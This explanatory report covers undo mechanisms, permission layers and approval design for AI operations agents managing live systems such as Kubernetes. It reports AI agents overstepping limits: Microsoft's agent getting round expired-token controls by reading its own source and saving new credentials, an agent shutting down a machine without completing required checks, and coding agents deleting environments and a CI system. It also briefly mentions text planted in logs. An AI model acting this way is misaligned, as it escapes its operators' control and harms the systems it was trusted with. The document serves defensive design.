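Suppose an administrator misconfigures a spam filter on Monday, and it deletes good mail until Wednesday. Restoring Monday's backup would lose everything that has arrived since. In Brown and Patterson's design, a program in front of the server logs every delivery and every user's action before the server handles it. On Wednesday the administrator rewinds all stored data to Monday, corrects the filter, and replays the log, so the good messages get through.

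The log records what each user intended, such as deleting a particular message, rather than what the faulty server did in response, because replaying the server's results would bring back the damage. The log also has to store relative times such as "yesterday" as absolute ones, because their meaning would change on replay.

The design can't undo what people have already seen. If the corrected filter removes a message that someone read on Tuesday, the mailbox no longer matches what that person remembers. The software checks for such contradictions during replay and runs a compensating step written for mail. Brown and Patterson report only a small loss of speed, and a single disk could hold days or weeks of log.

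Mail suits this approach because users reach the server through a few standard protocols, which the logging program can parse. A checkout service would be much harder to undo this way because each replayed order would charge the customer's card again unless the shop blocked the calls to the bank. Checkout also shares its data with other services that have not been rewound.

Two decades later, *GoEx* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposed undo as a way to supervise language models. The paper argued that people find it easier to judge the result of an action than the code beforehand, so an agent could act first if a person could reverse the result. For actions that can't be undone, the design limits the agent to risks its user accepts. For example, a user may tolerate a pizza delivered to the wrong address but not a mistake at the bank.

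Patil and colleagues also noted that undo depends heavily on access. Someone with full control of a database can usually reverse a change to it, but an agent using an outside mail provider may have to save a copy of a message before deleting it. Patil and colleagues counted deleting a sent Slack message as an undo, which Waghmare and Sufi would reject if the message was meant for outsiders.

### How STRATUS undoes failed repairs

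*STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) applies undo to the repair of live Kubernetes systems. It describes Stratus, the research agent from the SREGym comparison, which consists of four agents that run in a fixed order. A detection agent notices the failure and a diagnosis agent looks for the cause, both with read-only commands. A mitigation agent then plans and carries out a repair. If the repair makes things worse, an undo agent reverses it.

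To decide what counts as worse, the system calculates a severity score:

severity = w₁ × alerts + w₂ × violated service targets + w₃ × unhealthy machines

The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ are positive numbers, and a complete outage has infinite severity. Before a repair, the mitigation agent records the system's state. It then runs its commands and compares the severity scores from before and after. If severity has not risen, the change stays. Otherwise, the undo agent restores the recorded state.

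Chen and colleagues illustrate the rule with several repairs. In one, the agent moves work off a faulty machine. Severity rises from 12 to 18 during the move and ends at 9, so the change stays. In another, the agent installs a bad version of a program. Severity rises from 15 to 24 and then to 30, and the undo brings it back to 15.

They call the resulting guarantee transactional no-regression: between repairs, the system is never in a worse state than when the incident began. The proof is short. Each repair either ends with severity no higher than at its start or returns to its start, so no sequence of repairs can end above the original score. It depends on three assumptions:

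- Only one agent at a time can change the system.
- The undo restores the recorded state exactly.
- Each repair has a maximum length, which Chen and colleagues set at 20 commands.

Kubernetes makes the second assumption more plausible than elsewhere. Users describe the state they want, and Kubernetes works towards it, so restoring an old description often restores the system. The program puts each change and the object's earlier state on a stack, and the undo agent works through the stack from newest to oldest. The agent can't run commands that have no undo, such as deleting a whole namespace. When it tries to delete a file, a tool moves the file to a backup disk instead.

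When a repair fails, Stratus returns to the starting state and tries another plan, up to nine more times. It stops when the alert has cleared, customers' requests succeed and the pods are healthy. Chen and colleagues measured what undo contributes by removing it, using GPT-4o on 13 simulated failures from AIOpsLab and 18 from ITBench.

| Version of Stratus | AIOpsLab: solved | AIOpsLab: average time | ITBench: solved |
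|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 15.4% | 73 seconds | 11.1% |
| Retries without undo | 23.1% | 1,222 seconds | 50% |
| Retries with undo | 69.2% | 812 seconds | 50% |

In AIOpsLab, Stratus's first plan worked on only two of the 13 problems. Retrying without undo solved only one more, because each new attempt started with the damage left by the last one. With undo, Stratus solved nine.

In ITBench, undo made no difference to the success rate. In eight of the 18 problems, restarting the affected pods cleared the alerts because the artificial fault, unlike a wrong setting, didn't carry over to the new pods. Many of the agent's other mistakes, such as naming a program version that doesn't exist, were easy for it to notice and correct on the next attempt. Undo therefore seems most useful when a failed repair leaves damage that the next plan would have to work around. The AIOpsLab gain was measured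 on only 13 problems with a 2024 model, and a model that succeeds more often on its first attempt would gain less.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee applies only between repairs. Chen and colleagues describe what happens during a failed repair as invisible from outside, meaning invisible to the other agents, but customers are using the service the whole time. In the example with the bad program version, the agent first reduces the service to zero pods, so customers have a full outage until the undo finishes. The average AIOpsLab run took 812 seconds, or about 13.5 minutes, which is more than checkout's entire quarterly downtime allowance.

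The severity score can also be wrong about whether a repair helped. Like other measures based on errors, it misses incorrect data that triggers no alert. If an unrelated fault began during a good repair, severity might rise, and the undo agent would then reverse the repair.

Exact restoration is the hardest assumption to meet. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, the undo stack includes a deleted pod. Kubernetes can replace the pod but not what it held in memory. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their undo doesn't fully cover an application's own data or its interactions with outside services. The lock that admits one agent at a time also applies only to Stratus's own agents, so an engineer could still change the same settings by hand.

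*POLAR* (2026) objects instead that people can inspect Stratus's rollback only after the agent has acted. It proposes working out the recovery steps in advance and showing them with the request for approval. An engineer could then refuse a change because its undo looks wrong, even if the change itself looks reasonable.

### When undo erases a colleague's work

Waghmare and Sufi tested how an agent's undo affects work that colleagues did after the original change. They had an agent edit a text file, in some cases followed by a colleague's edit, and compared three ways to undo the agent's edit.

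The first method restores the whole saved file. The second does so only if nobody has changed the file since the agent did. The third, a three-way merge, compares the saved original, the agent's version and the current version to identify which changes the agent made. Each result in the table was the same for all four test files.

| After the agent's edit | Restore the saved file | Restore only if unchanged | Three-way merge |
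|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody edits the file | Original restored | Original restored | Original restored |
| A colleague edits another paragraph | Colleague's edit lost | Nothing undone; left to a person | Agent's edit removed, colleague's edit kept |
| A colleague edits the same line | Colleague's edit lost | Nothing undone; left to a person | Nothing undone; left to a person |

At the shop, the file might be the checkout configuration. If the agent shortens a timeout at 3 a.m. and a developer adds a new payment provider at 9 a.m., restoring the 3 a.m. copy at noon would remove the provider. A merge should work if the two settings are far enough apart in the file. Even then, someone should check the result, because the new provider may work with only one of the two timeouts.

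Waghmare and Sufi found a similar problem in Git, which stores a project's history as a chain of commits. The documented undo for the tool they tested steps back by one commit. This worked for an ordinary commit unless a colleague had since added another, in which case it removed the colleague's commit from the branch and left the agent's in place. Checking that the agent's commit was still the newest prevented this. The undo also failed for a commit that completed a merge of two lines of work, because it restored the files but not Git's record that a merge was in progress.

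In SQLite, a small database program, an agent can undo the creation of a table by dropping it. If the table numbers its rows automatically, the drop leaves behind an empty internal table, which is probably harmless. In another test, someone added a row before the undo, and the drop erased it. The database then looked the same as before the agent acted, so a check that compared only the start and end states would have missed the data loss.

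For single values, a conditional undo is safer. Suppose the agent changes a shoe's price from $80 to $60 by mistake. The undo can restore the $80 price only if the current price is still $60. If a colleague has since corrected it to $75, the undo changes nothing. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, conditional updates restored the agent's row, kept later changes to other rows, and left the row alone if someone had changed it again. An ordinary rollback command did nothing, because the database had already made the agent's change permanent.

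The researchers chose these cases to probe particular weaknesses, so the results don't measure how often undo fails in practice. Each later edit was also complete before the undo began, whereas in a live system a colleague might save a file between the agent's check and its restore. A database can prevent this by combining the check and the restore in a single conditional command. Similarly, the Kubernetes API server can reject an update prepared from an outdated copy of an object.

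### Effects outside the checkpoint

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a system's state, and restoring it reverts only what the copy contains. If the agent emails customers, pages the database team and asks a payment company for a refund, restoring the cluster from a checkpoint undoes none of these actions.

Restoring the agent can repeat actions it has already taken. Ordinary programs make retries safe by giving each request an identifier, so that a payment company can recognise the second attempt. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that a language model writes its request afresh each time. If the program derives the identifier from the request's text, a slightly different wording produces a different identifier, and the customer gets two refunds.

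*ACRFence* (2026) proposes keeping a log of irreversible calls outside the agent. After a restore, a language model compares each new call with the log. It ignores details that naturally vary, such as the time, and compares those that express intent, such as the amount and recipient. If the call repeats an earlier one, the system returns the recorded response instead of running the call again. If the call differs in substance, the system blocks it until someone explicitly starts a new branch of the work. The comparison depends on the model's judgement, so a payment system's own check for duplicates is still useful.

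The agent's context may also be wrong after an undo. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) warns that statements about the system can become stale when the system is rolled back. If the context still includes "checkout has twelve pods" after an undo to ten, the agent may plan to use capacity that is gone. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the agent's context together with the system and keeps a separate record of earlier attempts so that the agent can avoid repeating them. A simpler precaution is to read the system's state again after every undo.

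Restoring the agent alone often wouldn't help. Wang, Wen and colleagues had a language model analyse 95 failed runs of multi-agent research systems. It judged that going back to just before the first error would have been enough in 35 runs, and that in 56 the restored agent would have followed the same faulty plan or policy again. Most of the tasks were research questions, so the proportions may differ in operations.

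### What a usable undo needs

Suppose that at 03:20 the agent again protects a struggling database, by cutting the limit on new orders from 400 a minute to 200. To undo this, it needs the old limit and permission to restore it. The tool should store the old limit where it will survive an agent crash, and refuse to make the change if it can't. Similarly, when Waghmare and Sufi's design fails to capture the old setting, it treats the action as one that can't be undone.

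An agent's permission to undo a change can expire before the agent needs it. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, found no benchmark that tests whether an agent whose authority has lapsed can still undo its earlier changes. If an administrator lends the agent permissions for a single operation, as Microsoft's product allows, those permissions should also cover undoing it and last as long as the change does.

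The team has to test the undo before an incident. They could lower and restore the limit on a quiet afternoon, then repeat the test with a colleague changing the limit before it is restored. The second test shows whether the undo preserves later changes. If an engineer has lowered the limit further, to 100, the agent should leave it there and tell the engineer.

The record of a change should include the latest time at which the undo is expected to work, because saved copies expire, colleagues build on the change, and a later release may remove the setting. A temporary limit also has to end. If everyone forgets about a limit on checkout, it will keep turning customers away after the original problem is over.

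A timer outside the agent can restore the old limit after 30 minutes unless an engineer extends the timer. Network engineers use such timers when they reconfigure distant routers, because a mistake might cut off their own connection. The shop's timer should first check whether the database is still overloaded. If it is, the timer should keep the lower limit and page an engineer, because doubling the flow of orders could start the outage again.

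## How are limits on unattended actions enforced and widened?

A rule such as "the agent may restart one checkout pod a night" has no effect unless a program can refuse the second restart, and the agent must not be able to change that program. *Stop restricting the agent. Start restricting its environment* (Mehta, 2026) describes an early test in which Microsoft's operations agent got around its controls. After its GitHub access token expired, the agent read its own source code, worked out the login procedure, asked a researcher to complete the login, and saved the new tokens for later use. It was trying to finish its task and had not been attacked. The program that should have controlled its access was in files it could read.

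### Permission and approval

An agent's permissions, which determine what it can reach, can be set separately from whether it needs approval before acting. According to Microsoft's *Run Modes*, part of the documentation for Azure SRE Agent, the agent asks before changing cloud resources in Review mode and acts immediately in Autonomous mode, but it needs permission to make the change in both modes.

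| Mode | The agent has permission | The agent lacks permission |
|---|---|---|
| Review | It asks a person, then makes the change | It asks a person, then asks to borrow that person's access |
| Autonomous | It makes the change | It asks to borrow a person's access |

When an agent has permission to delete databases but needs approval each time, it is only as safe as the person who answers its requests. Without that permission, it can't delete a database after a careless approval unless someone also gives it access. Organizations should therefore remove permissions for actions the agent should never take and use approval for actions that are right in some circumstances and wrong in others.

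### One restart, layer by layer

In the checkout incident, the model's request to restart the leaking pod could pass through the following layers, all outside the model.

| Layer | What it does with the restart | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Checks that the agent's own account may evict checkout pods | Actions outside the account's role |
| Typed tool | Accepts only a service, a pod and an incident number | Commands that have no matching field, such as deleting a namespace |
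| Policy check | Tests the shop's conditions against the current state of the cluster | A restart during a rollout, or with too few healthy pods |
| Dry run | Asks Kubernetes to check the eviction without carrying it out | A request that the disruption budget would block |
| Rate and repeat limits | Count recent checkout restarts by all agents | A second restart the same night |
| Execution | Evicts the pod, using a credential that works only for this request | Reuse of the credential for something else |
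| Verification | Waits for the new pod to be ready and the error rate to fall | More changes on top of a failed repair |
| Log | Records the request, the results of the checks and the outcome | Later confusion about who did what |
| Emergency stop | Lets an engineer halt the agent at any point | Faults that the other layers miss |

If a check fails, the surrounding program either refuses the request or sends it to an engineer.

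At Google, Papapanagiotou and colleagues require agents to have identities separate from people's and to get access only when they need it. An agent that used an engineer's login could do everything the engineer can, and its actions would be logged under the engineer's name. Microsoft went further after the GitHub incident. Its agent's tools now get a placeholder instead of a real credential, and a proxy outside the agent's environment replaces the placeholder with the real one. Each placeholder works once, for one tool call, one destination and one operation.

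A typed tool has named fields and accepts only certain values, so it allows few actions. Almost anything can be done from a command line, so someone has to list what to block. Microsoft lets its agent run any command for managing Azure except deletions and commands for Key Vault, which stores passwords and keys. Customers can add their own blocking rules, but Microsoft notes that a rule for shell commands doesn't cover Python scripts. Mehta reports that Microsoft recently closed a similar gap, which had let the agent carry out an action blocked in one tool through another channel.

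The policy check has to get its evidence from the system itself, because the model may fill in missing evidence from memory. Microsoft instructed its agent to complete five safety checks before shutting down a virtual machine. In one run, the logging service became unavailable after the third check. The agent recalled a similar case in which a shutdown had been safe and shut down the machine. A program that ran the five checks itself could have treated a missing answer as a failure. Microsoft is now building a guard outside the model that scores each action by what it does, what it affects, and whether the evidence is current and corroborated. Mehta describes this as the least settled part of the design.

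Google requires a dry run from every system its agents use. For checkout, a dry run can confirm that the disruption budget allows the eviction, but not that the replacement will start or that the old program has saved its orders. The control program that carries out Google's repairs also confirms that the action belongs to an open incident and looks for other actions already under way.

The log is reliable only if the agent can't edit it. AWS keeps a journal of its agent's reasoning and actions that the agent can't alter, so text planted in a log file can't make the agent erase the record of what it did. The shop should also record requests that the policy check blocks. If the same restart is blocked five nights in a row, either the agent is misreading the fault or the rule is too strict.

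For emergencies, Google's engineers have a "Red Button" that can pause all agent actions in progress, block new ones, or withdraw the right to act without approval across the company. Such a stop shouldn't depend on the system that is failing, as the repair did in OpenAI's 2024 outage. The shop could put its stop in the program between the model and the tools, where it would still work if Kubernetes did not respond. But stopping an agent doesn't undo its work. If an engineer presses the button after the agent has drained traffic from a group of machines but before it has sent the traffic back, the machines stay drained. The stop should also list unfinished actions so that engineers can see what was left incomplete.

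### How harmless actions add up to an outage

Suppose the checkout service's ten pods are running at 65% of capacity and a replacement takes 35 seconds to become ready. Restarting one pod raises the load on the other nine to 72%. An agent could restart all ten without harming customers if it waited for each replacement to become ready. But if it restarted one every ten seconds, four would sometimes be down at once, leaving the other six with 108% of the load they can handle. If a bad setting kept new pods from starting, even a slow sequence of restarts would eventually take down the whole service.

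A check that looks at each restart separately could approve all ten. A disruption budget that requires nine available pods would stop both sequences, provided the tool uses evictions. However, the budget doesn't cover every way to remove capacity. Three agents might act within the same minute:

| Action | Pods lost | Load on the rest if this were the only action |
|---|---|---|
| Restart a leaking pod | 1 | 72% |
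| Reduce the number of pods to save money | 2 | 81% |
| Drain a group of machines that runs two checkout pods | 2 | 81% |
| All three together | 5 | 130% |

The limit should therefore apply to the total missing capacity, whichever commands removed it. The shop could let agents remove at most two pods' worth of checkout capacity at once. Each tool would report how much capacity an action would remove, and the control program would reserve that amount before approving the action. If the program counted only finished actions, it could approve two simultaneous requests that together exceed the limit.

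Detecting repetition is a weaker safeguard. AWS announced in May 2026 that its agent detects repeated identical tool calls and tries a different approach. This helps when an agent keeps retrying a failing call, but it would miss an agent that restarts pod 1 and then pod 2, because those calls differ. The new approach may also be riskier than the original, for example if the agent attempts a larger repair after a failed restart.

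Approving a sequence of actions as a whole doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow it. Mehta points out that an agent can make hundreds of tool calls in one incident and change its plan between any two. Approving only the plan therefore leaves the later calls unchecked, but if a person has to approve every call, the agent saves little work. Bindschaedler's system has a separate program carry out the approved plan, so the agent can't depart from it partway through.

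### Why a tool's own label can't decide

MCP tools can carry annotations that mark them as read-only, destructive or "open-world" (able to interact with systems outside a fixed set). A read-only annotation alone doesn't make a tool safe to run without approval, because nothing forces the tool to behave as labelled. The MCP specification therefore treats annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted source.

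Even honest labels leave out much of what the decision needs. Waghmare and Sufi translated the annotations of 481 tools into their reversibility classes, R0 to R4, using a fixed rule:

| Annotation | Class |
|---|---|
| Read-only | R0, no effect |
| Can change things, open-world | R4, irreversible |
| Can change things, not open-world, not destructive | R1, restorable |
| Can change things, not open-world, destructive | R3, hard to recover |

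They then compared the results with the ratings in their draft registry. The two differed for 118 tools, or about a quarter. The annotations gave 85 of these tools a higher class and 33 a lower one. If tools in class R2 or above needed approval, relying on the annotations would let the agent use 20 tools without the approval that the registry would require. It would also require approval for 41 tools that the registry would let the agent use without asking.

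These figures don't measure how often the annotations are wrong, because the registry's ratings are drafts, and a reviewer later raised many of them. Some of the disagreement arises because no combination of annotations translates to R2, the class for actions that a further step can remedy. The annotations therefore differ from the registry's ratings for all 13 R2 tools in the comparison.

A label describes a tool in general, but the risk of using it depends on the target and the state of the system. The tool can also change after review. Mehta reports that an MCP server could silently expand what it offered after Microsoft had connected it, and that the protocol provided no way to detect this.

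The shop could use annotations only to add caution. The agent has to ask before using a tool marked destructive, and a tool marked read-only still needs an engineer's review before the agent may use it freely. The program could store a copy of the reviewed description and block the tool if the description changes. This wouldn't catch a change in the tool's behaviour that leaves the description the same, so the permissions on the tool's account still have to limit what it can do.

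### Two failures and the missing layers

In December 2025, a fault interrupted AWS Cost Explorer, a service that shows customers what they spend. The Financial Times blamed Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. According to CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*, the newspaper's sources said that Kiro had decided to "delete and re-create the environment". The newspaper's article, *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, also covers a second incident and cites employees who said that Amazon gave its AI tools the same permissions as their users. In both incidents, the engineers did not need the second person's approval that would normally be required.

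Amazon rejected this account. It attributed the interruption to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI", and said the interruption affected one service in one of 39 regions and prompted no customer inquiries. It also told the Financial Times that Kiro requests authorization by default and that the engineer had broader permissions than expected. According to The Decoder, Amazon called it "a coincidence that AI tools were involved", saying any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem.

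Both accounts describe permissions that were too broad. If the engineer approved the deletion when Kiro asked, the approval gate worked but the review failed. If the engineer's settings let Kiro act without asking, there was no gate. In either case, giving Kiro a separate account that couldn't delete that environment would have prevented the deletion. Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have made the same mistake. That is also a reason not to let an agent inherit an engineer's role, since it would inherit every permission the engineer was given by mistake.

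The second failure was a small company's own mistake, described in HelixML's *An AI Agent Deleted Our CI System* (2026). While waiting for a flight to take off, the writer gave the coding agent Claude Code command-line access to the company's live Kubernetes cluster. By the time the plane reached 10,000 feet, the agent had deleted the system that builds and tests the company's code. The writer spent half the flight rebuilding it over a slow connection, while colleagues sent passwords and keys by WhatsApp.

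HelixML blames the Kubernetes command line, arguing that an agent that can use it to resize a disk can also use it to delete one. That was true of this agent's access, but a Kubernetes role can let an account modify an object without letting it delete that object. The agent therefore lacked a narrow role as well as an approval gate. Nobody could stop it either, because its only supervisor was on a plane.

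The company has since removed the agent's access to the cluster. The agent can now only propose changes to the configuration files, and a person has to accept each proposal before other software applies it. In the first test, an alert predicted that a disk with less than 9% of its space left would fill up within four days. The agent proposed a one-line change to increase the disk's size from 8 to 20 gigabytes and warned that the installation software might not apply it. The change worked without downtime. HelixML sells the product that runs this agent, so a single success is weak evidence of how well it works. The company acknowledges that the method is too slow if a disk will be full in 20 minutes, and that it is less useful for new faults that require looking at logs and pods.

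### What Microsoft, AWS and Google allow

As of October 2026, the three companies let their agents investigate without asking but have different rules for changes.

| Agent | Changes | Outer limits |
|---|---|---|
| Azure SRE Agent | Need approval in Review mode; run immediately in Autonomous mode | Blocks delete and Key Vault commands, and can't modify resources that an administrator has locked as read-only |
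| AWS DevOps Agent | Off by default; when switched on, each one needs approval | Refuses deletions and anything outside a list that AWS maintains, even with approval |
| Google's AI Operator | Run without approval for minor incidents; need approval for critical operations | Can act only through a control program with a selected set of tools |

A team that accepts Microsoft's defaults may let its agent act autonomously on incidents in live systems, where Microsoft recommends Review mode. A new agent starts in Review mode, but each incident response plan, which determines how the agent handles a type of incident, has its own setting. In March, Microsoft's documentation gave Review as the default for these plans and treated the agent's overall mode as a ceiling. By June, Microsoft had changed the default to Autonomous, and the overall mode applied only to plans with no setting of their own.

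Mehta's August article describes a stricter policy that requires human approval for every change in production. He may be describing how Microsoft runs the agent on its own systems. Customers should check the setting in each response plan.

Review mode applies only to operations on Azure resources, so the agent can still send emails and post in Microsoft Teams without approval. Customers can add rules that allow a tool, block it or require approval, but in Autonomous mode the agent automatically approves any action for which a rule requires approval. To make sure that a person sees the request, an administrator can write a hook, a custom check that runs before the tool and can require approval in either mode. Hooks are also risky, because one that allows an action overrides even a rule that blocks it.

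In June 2026, AWS's agent could open tickets and support cases but couldn't alter a customer's resources. In August, AWS added "directed actions", which let the agent make changes when a person asks for them. During an investigation, the agent may propose a repair but never makes the change unattended. AWS's *ApprovalAction* describes how approval works. The agent pauses and sends an approval request with an identifier. The person's answer includes that identifier, which the service uses to find the paused action and resume or reject it.

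For each approved action, AWS issues the agent temporary credentials that cover only that operation and the resources involved. AWS's *AIDevOpsAgentActionsPolicy*, a ready-made set of permissions for approved changes, sets the maximum these credentials can allow. It permits nearly everything except managing identities and credentials.

Takayama (2026), in *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations*, tested this by deliberately creating two network faults. The first repair needed a new firewall rule. The ready-made permissions allowed it, but AWS's list of supported actions did not, so the agent couldn't proceed. The second repair was to add a missing network route. The agent asked for approval, Takayama gave it, and the application recovered. A narrow list like this prevents some mistakes but also blocks some correct repairs.

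Google describes how much its agents may do on a scale of five levels.

| Level | What the agent does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing | Investigate, decide and make the change |
| L1 | Investigates and suggests a cause | Decide and make the change |
| L2 | Also makes the change, once a person approves | Approve or refuse each change |
| L3 | Acts without approval in specific, well-defined situations | Handle anything new |
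| L4 | Plans and carries out a repair with several steps, and adapts it if it fails | Set the limits |

AI Operator works at L3 for minor incidents and at L2 for critical operations. If the agent requests an L3 action while the risk score is high or the system is in an unusual state, the control program lowers the request to L2 and sends it to an engineer.

The disadvantage is that a large outage puts many services in an unusual state, so many requests could be downgraded at once. Engineers could then get the most approval requests when they have the least time to read them. The shop could limit this by having the program hold back less urgent requests during a major incident.

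### How carefully people read approval requests

Claude Code asks programmers for approval before it runs commands or edits files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the result approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users approved 93% of these requests earlier in 2026, according to the newsletter Resilient Cyber, and 97% by August, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

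A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, since most of the commands are probably safe. A better test is to show people commands known to be dangerous, which Anthropic did, according to the software blog Hyrax. The human testers stopped 143 of 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Their rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's classifier, a program that judges each command automatically, stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89%, and its rate did not fall during a session.

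Anthropic used its comparison to justify making the classifier the default for many customers, so it had an interest in the result. The testers were also reviewing a coding agent's commands, and an on-call engineer who gets one request a night may read it much more carefully than someone reading their fiftieth of the day. Even so, the figures suggest that frequent approval requests stop only a small share of mistakes.

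They also change the earlier comparison of acting alone with asking for approval, which assumed that reviewers catch half of all errors. In the case where a wrong action leaves $100,000 of harm, asking cost $900 and saved $5,050. If reviewers catch 13.6% of errors, asking saves about $1,370. If they catch 5%, it saves $505, which is less than it costs, so the shop would have to improve the review or take the tool away from the agent.

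Hyrax also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, and infers that people read plans carefully but click through individual commands. This is plausible, though people may also reject a safe plan because they want something different. If the inference is right, the shop should ask an engineer to approve one short repair plan instead of six commands. A program must then ensure that the agent does only what the plan says.

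A classifier can also block clearly dangerous actions, let routine ones through, and leave only the doubtful cases to the engineer. It shouldn't be the only protection, since Anthropic's classifier missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands.

### Shadow runs and clean records

Before letting an agent act without approval, a team can test it in shadow runs. The agent gets the same alerts as the engineer and records what it would do, but its tools for making changes are switched off. The team then compares the agent's proposals with what the engineer did. These runs are safe, but they test only the agent's decisions, not the effects of its actions. If the agent proposed a restart and the engineer rolled back a release instead, the team doesn't learn whether the restart would have worked.

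Google tests its agents every night on recent real incidents. A language model grades their reasoning, and fixed rules check whether the proposed repair exactly matches the correct one. The correct answers come in three grades: simple automatic rules produce Bronze, human experts verify Gold, and programs calibrated against Gold produce Silver. To advance to L3 for a particular kind of incident, an agent needs a sustained and statistically significant success rate on the Gold data. Papapanagiotou and colleagues don't give the required rate.

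When an engineer marks an incident as mitigated, Google's software suggests what fixed it, and the engineer accepts, changes or rejects the suggestion. Google collects Gold answers this way because it takes little effort. But this is another approval request, so engineers may accept wrong suggestions without reading them, and Google would then judge its agents against wrong answers. Google also selects a varied sample of incidents for manual review, which could reveal such errors.

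Microsoft advises its customers to start in Review mode, watch the agent's proposals for two to four weeks, and then switch to Autonomous mode for the kinds of action they always approve. But constant approval may reflect the reviewer's habits as much as the agent's accuracy, so the team should check whether each approved action worked.

Four weeks may also be too short. Suppose each run fails with probability f, independently of the others. The chance that n runs in a row all succeed is then (1 − f) to the power n. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean record:

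f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n when n is large

For 300 runs without a failure, f is about 1%. If the true failure rate were higher, a clean record this long would occur less than 5% of the time, so the team can be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%. The last column shows how long it would take to collect the runs at two suitable incidents a week.

| Runs without a failure | The failure rate could still be | Time needed |
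|---|---|---|
| 8 | 31% | 4 weeks |
| 50 | 6% | 6 months |
| 150 | 2% | 17 months |
| 300 | 1% | Nearly 3 years |

An agent needs a longer record of clean runs when its mistakes would do more lasting harm. In the earlier comparison, if a wrong action left no lasting harm, acting alone was better until the agent was wrong two times in three, and eight clean runs would be enough to rule out that error rate. If a wrong action left $100,000 of harm, the agent had to be wrong less than 2% of the time, which would take about 150 clean runs to show. HelixML plans to let its agent enlarge disks without review after 50 correct changes. The failure rate could still be as high as 6%, but this may be acceptable because an oversized disk costs little.

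A single failure weakens the record considerably. With one failure in 300 runs, the true failure rate could be as high as 1.6%. The agent would need about 470 runs in total, with no further failures, to bring that upper bound back below 1%.

The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent and that future incidents resemble past ones. If 250 of 300 successful restarts fixed the same leak in checkout, they are weak evidence that restarting the payment service will work. Similarly, a record from quiet nights is weak evidence of how the agent will perform on the day of a big sale. A new model, a changed prompt or a redesigned service can make the old record misleading, and a vendor may switch models without any action by the customer. Google's nightly tests help because they use recent incidents, and Google also uses them to decide whether to release a new version of an agent.

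The shop will never have Google's volume of incidents, but it can replay its own past incidents after each change to the agent and introduce faults into a test cluster to check whether the repairs work. It can also widen the limits in small steps, for example by allowing unattended restarts of one checkout pod at night before allowing them for other services or during the day. If one unattended run of an action causes harm, the control program should immediately require human approval for that action until an engineer has found out why.
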